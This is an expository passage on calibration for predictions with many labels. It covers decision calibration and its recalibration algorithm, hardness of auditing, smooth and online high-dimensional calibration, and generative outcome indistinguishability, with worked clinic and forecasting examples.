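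*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) identifies exactly which decision makers can rely on confidence calibration. They either name a label, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or say "I don't know" and take a fixed loss. For someone who names "mole" in this example, the expected loss computed from the prediction, 0.6, matches the actual average loss. The clinic's task is different because it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels.

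### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues took outcome indistinguishability as their model and let decision makers serve as the tests. A predictor is *decision calibrated* for $K$ actions if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(p(x)), y^*)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(p(x)), y^p)]$$

for every loss $\ell$ with $K$ actions and every rule $\delta$ that is the best response for some loss with $K$ actions, not necessarily $\ell$. As with two outcomes, the equation rules out surprises when $\delta$ is the decision maker's own best response, and applying it to the other rules as well rules out regret relative to them. If the number of actions is unlimited, the definition is equivalent to full calibration.

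Limiting the actions makes the condition much easier to check. The expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the list, so the lists for which one action is best form a region with flat boundaries. A rule with $K$ actions cuts the set of all lists into at most $K$ such regions. Zhao and colleagues show that the largest difference between real and simulated loss, for losses scaled to a fixed size, is

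$$\sum_{a=1}^{K} \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y^* - p(x))\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(p(x)) = a]\big]\Big\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The average prediction in each region has to match the average outcome there. In the clinic's case, each group is one region, with errors of 0.2 for moles and 0.2 in the opposite direction for melanomas. Each region holds half of the patients and contributes $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$, so the sum is about 0.28.

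Flat cuts are simple enough to learn from moderate samples. With $n$ cases, the error in estimating the worst sum is at most about $K^{3/2}k/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For two actions and an error of 0.1, this means about 80,000 cases for ten labels and 8 million for 100 labels, far fewer than the 43 trillion cells.

A decision maker with $K$ actions is no worse off under this relaxation. For each action, Zhao and colleagues replace the predictions that lead to it with their average. The resulting predictor makes at most $K$ different predictions, is fully calibrated and leads to the same actions. The averages depend on the loss, so different decision makers get different calibrated predictors from the same original.

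### The recalibration algorithm and its experiments

Zhao and colleagues repair a predictor as follows, much like the audit-and-update procedure for two outcomes.

1. Find the rule with $K$ actions for which the sum above is largest. If the sum is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
2. In each region of this rule, compute the average of $y^* - p(x)$.
3. Add that average to every prediction in the region, adjust the results so that they are valid probabilities, and go back to step 1.

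In the clinic's example, one round turns the predictions into the real frequencies. In general, if region $a$ has a share $\pi_a$ of the cases and an average error $d_a$, the update lowers the squared error by at least $\sum_a \pi_a \|d_a\|^2$. This reduction is at least the square of the sum in step 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so it is more than $\varepsilon^2$. The squared error starts at 2 or less, so the procedure stops within $2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Zhao and colleagues state a looser bound of order $K/\varepsilon^2$, which also holds for the softened version they ran.

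They tested that version on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories, using a neural network that was right about 90 percent of the time. When the decision was whether to treat, the real loss was generally much higher than the predictions implied, but the two nearly matched after recalibration. With 500 randomly generated losses for three actions, both the average and the worst gap between expected and real loss shrank within about five rounds, and by more than with Dirichlet calibration, an established method for several labels. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and squared error fell by 0.010.

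The actual loss improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that decision makers would have known what loss to expect. The theory didn't guarantee even this, because with about 1,500 images for recalibration, three actions and seven labels, the sample bound allows an error of about 0.9, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhao and colleagues also used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. With all 1,000 categories, the gap still shrank, but by less, and the algorithm needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. Dirichlet calibration did far worse with this many categories.

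### Which notions can be checked efficiently?

The bound on the number of cases does not limit the computing time, and step 1 has to search through all flat cuts. Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp cuts with gradual ones and searched by gradient descent, but did not prove that this finds the worst rule. Gopalan and colleagues show that such a proof is unlikely to exist, because even for two actions, finding the worst cut is as hard as agnostically learning *halfspaces*, the regions on one side of a flat cut. Under a standard hardness assumption, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in $k$.

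One proposal, *projected smooth calibration*, allows only weights of the form $\varphi(a \cdot v)$. Here $a \cdot v$ is a weighted sum of the $k$ probabilities, with coefficients between −1 and 1, and $\varphi$ is a slowly changing function. For every set of labels, such as all cancers, the summed probability is then close to some calibrated yes-or-no predictor. However, there may be no single calibrated list of probabilities that produces all of these yes-or-no predictors.

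| Notion | Cases needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Full calibration | exponential in $k$ | exponential in $k$ |
| Decision calibration, two actions | polynomial in $k$ | probably not polynomial in $k$ |
| Projected smooth calibration, error $\alpha$ | $k^{O(1/\alpha)}$ | $k^{O(1/\alpha)}$ |

For a fixed $\alpha$, the last row is polynomial in $k$, but the exponent grows quickly as $\alpha$ shrinks. Gopalan and colleagues prove, again under standard assumptions, that no algorithm can be polynomial in both $k$ and $1/\alpha$.

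The softer weights also protect decision makers less. When the clinic asks whether a lesion is cancer, the predictions 0.6 and 0.4 are close together, so the smooth calibration error is only 0.02, even though the clinic's regret is 0.2. For better protection, the clinic would have to add noise to the predictions or respond to them more gradually, as with two outcomes.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, build the softer response into the definition. They consider outcomes that are quantities, such as investment returns, and people whose loss is not proportional to the outcome, such as investors who especially fear a large drop. Such an investor needs more than a predicted average return, so the predictor estimates $m$ features of the outcome, for example its square. With exact best responses, checking decision calibration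 takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ cases, and $m$ may be very large or infinite.

Tang and colleagues therefore assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \cdot \text{predicted loss}}$. With $\beta = 10$, the clinic would remove a lesion with a predicted cancer probability of 0.6 about 88 percent of the time. The number of cases then doesn't depend on $m$. It grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^6$ for a finite-sample version of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a factor of 100. The algorithm still has to search for the worst loss, and Tang and colleagues assume a subroutine that can do this.

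*Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_{p}$ Error* (2025) changes how the errors are added up, using an $\ell_p$ norm with $p > 1$, which gives many small errors less weight than a plain sum does. Its algorithm recalibrates a given predictor using a number of cases polynomial in $k$ and preserves the predictor's accuracy. The bound on the remaining error is of order $\beta^{(p-1)/p}$ for a step parameter $\beta$, so it becomes useless as $p$ approaches 1, where the errors are added as in the ECE.

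### Online forecasts with many labels

A forecaster, who chooses the predictions, has an easier task than an auditor, who must check someone else's. Anyone can use past cases to produce a calibrated predictor by always predicting the overall label frequencies. This no longer works against an opponent who picks the outcomes, but the forecaster can still choose which lists of probabilities to predict.

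Traditional methods use a grid. Farina and Perdomo obtain a total ECE of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ for outcomes with $d$ dimensions, which is the familiar $T^{2/3}$ for $d = 1$. Ten labels have nine free probabilities, so $d = 9$ and reaching an average error of 0.1 takes about $10^{11}$ days, ignoring constants.

Earlier papers had conjectured that exponential time was unavoidable. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) gave the first method that is polynomial in the number of labels $k$ for any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$. It takes about $k^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ rounds, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced this to $k^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ with a simple algorithm. Each day, the forecaster averages all past outcomes with weights proportional to $1, \tfrac13, \tfrac15,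 \dots$, starting from the most recent, and stores the result. The forecaster then picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights, and states it as the forecast. For example, after a dry day, a snowy day and a rainy day, in that order, the new average is 65 percent rain, 22 percent snow and 13 percent dry. The forecaster states this average with probability 0.65 and otherwise states one of the two older averages.

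If we set the unknown constants to 1 and ignore logarithms, then for 1,000 labels and an error of 0.1, a grid takes about $10^{1000}$ rounds, the 2025 method $10^{300}$ and the new method $10^{30}$. Fishelson and Mohri mention next-token prediction, where each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary is a label. With 100,000 tokens, the new method would take about $10^{50}$ rounds under the same assumptions, so the progress is still theoretical for this use.

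### Outcomes richer than labels

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) is not restricted to yes-or-no outcomes, as the original work on it noted. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to outcomes such as the length of a hospital stay. In the strongest version, *generative OI*, the predictor gives each case a complete probability distribution over outcomes. The simulated outcome is drawn from this distribution, and the tests may use all of it.

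The algorithm that builds such a predictor for $N$ possible outcomes starts with the uniform distribution for every case. If a test outputs 1 too rarely on simulated outcomes, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every outcome on which the test outputs 1 by $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the test outputs 1 too often, the algorithm divides instead. Dwork and colleagues track the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from nature's distribution to the predicted one, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. It is at most $\ln N$ at the start and falls by at least $\varepsilon^2/4$ in every round, so there are at most $4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 2,800 rounds for a thousand outcomes and 5,500 for a million. The number of cases needed also grows only with $\log N$, but the computing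 time grows in proportion to $N$.

A simpler option is to assume a family such as the normal distributions and predict only a mean and a variance. But if the assumption is wrong, some test may always be able to distinguish the predicted distribution from the real outcomes, whatever the predicted mean and variance. For example, if a hospital records stays in whole days, a test can detect samples from a normal distribution because they are almost never whole numbers.

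One can also predict statistics without assuming a family, and require only that some way of generating outcomes with those statistics passes all the tests. The same way must pass every test, because otherwise a wrong prediction could pass each test with a different simulation. Suppose borrowers repay either a quarter or half of a loan, equally often, and the predictor states a mean of one half. One test outputs 1 if the share repaid is at most a half, which is always true in reality. Simulated outcomes with a mean of one half match this only if every borrower repays exactly half. Another test outputs 1 if the share is at most a quarter, which happens half the time in reality but never in this simulation. Another simulation with the same mean can match the second test, but it can't also match the first.

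Calibrating a predicted variance raises a further problem, because even the correct predictor can fail a check that groups patients by predicted variance alone. Suppose half of all patients stay exactly two days and half exactly six, and the record shows which. The true variance for each patient is 0, so the check puts them all in one group, where the variance is 4. Grouping by predicted mean as well solves this by separating the two kinds of patients. Dwork and colleagues show that the tests must take the predicted mean into account, because otherwise a predictor that always gives a variance of 0 can pass.

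Gopalan and Hu list efficient and meaningful notions of calibration for many labels and for the "generative setting" among the questions still open in 2025. Part of the difficulty is the amount of computation that generative OI requires. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ texts of 100 words. Since $\ln 10^{400}$ is only about 921, fewer than 400,000 rounds would be enough for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but the general algorithm would have to adjust the probability of every possible text. Dwork and colleagues recommend using known structure in the outcomes, such as sparsity, to reduce the computation.
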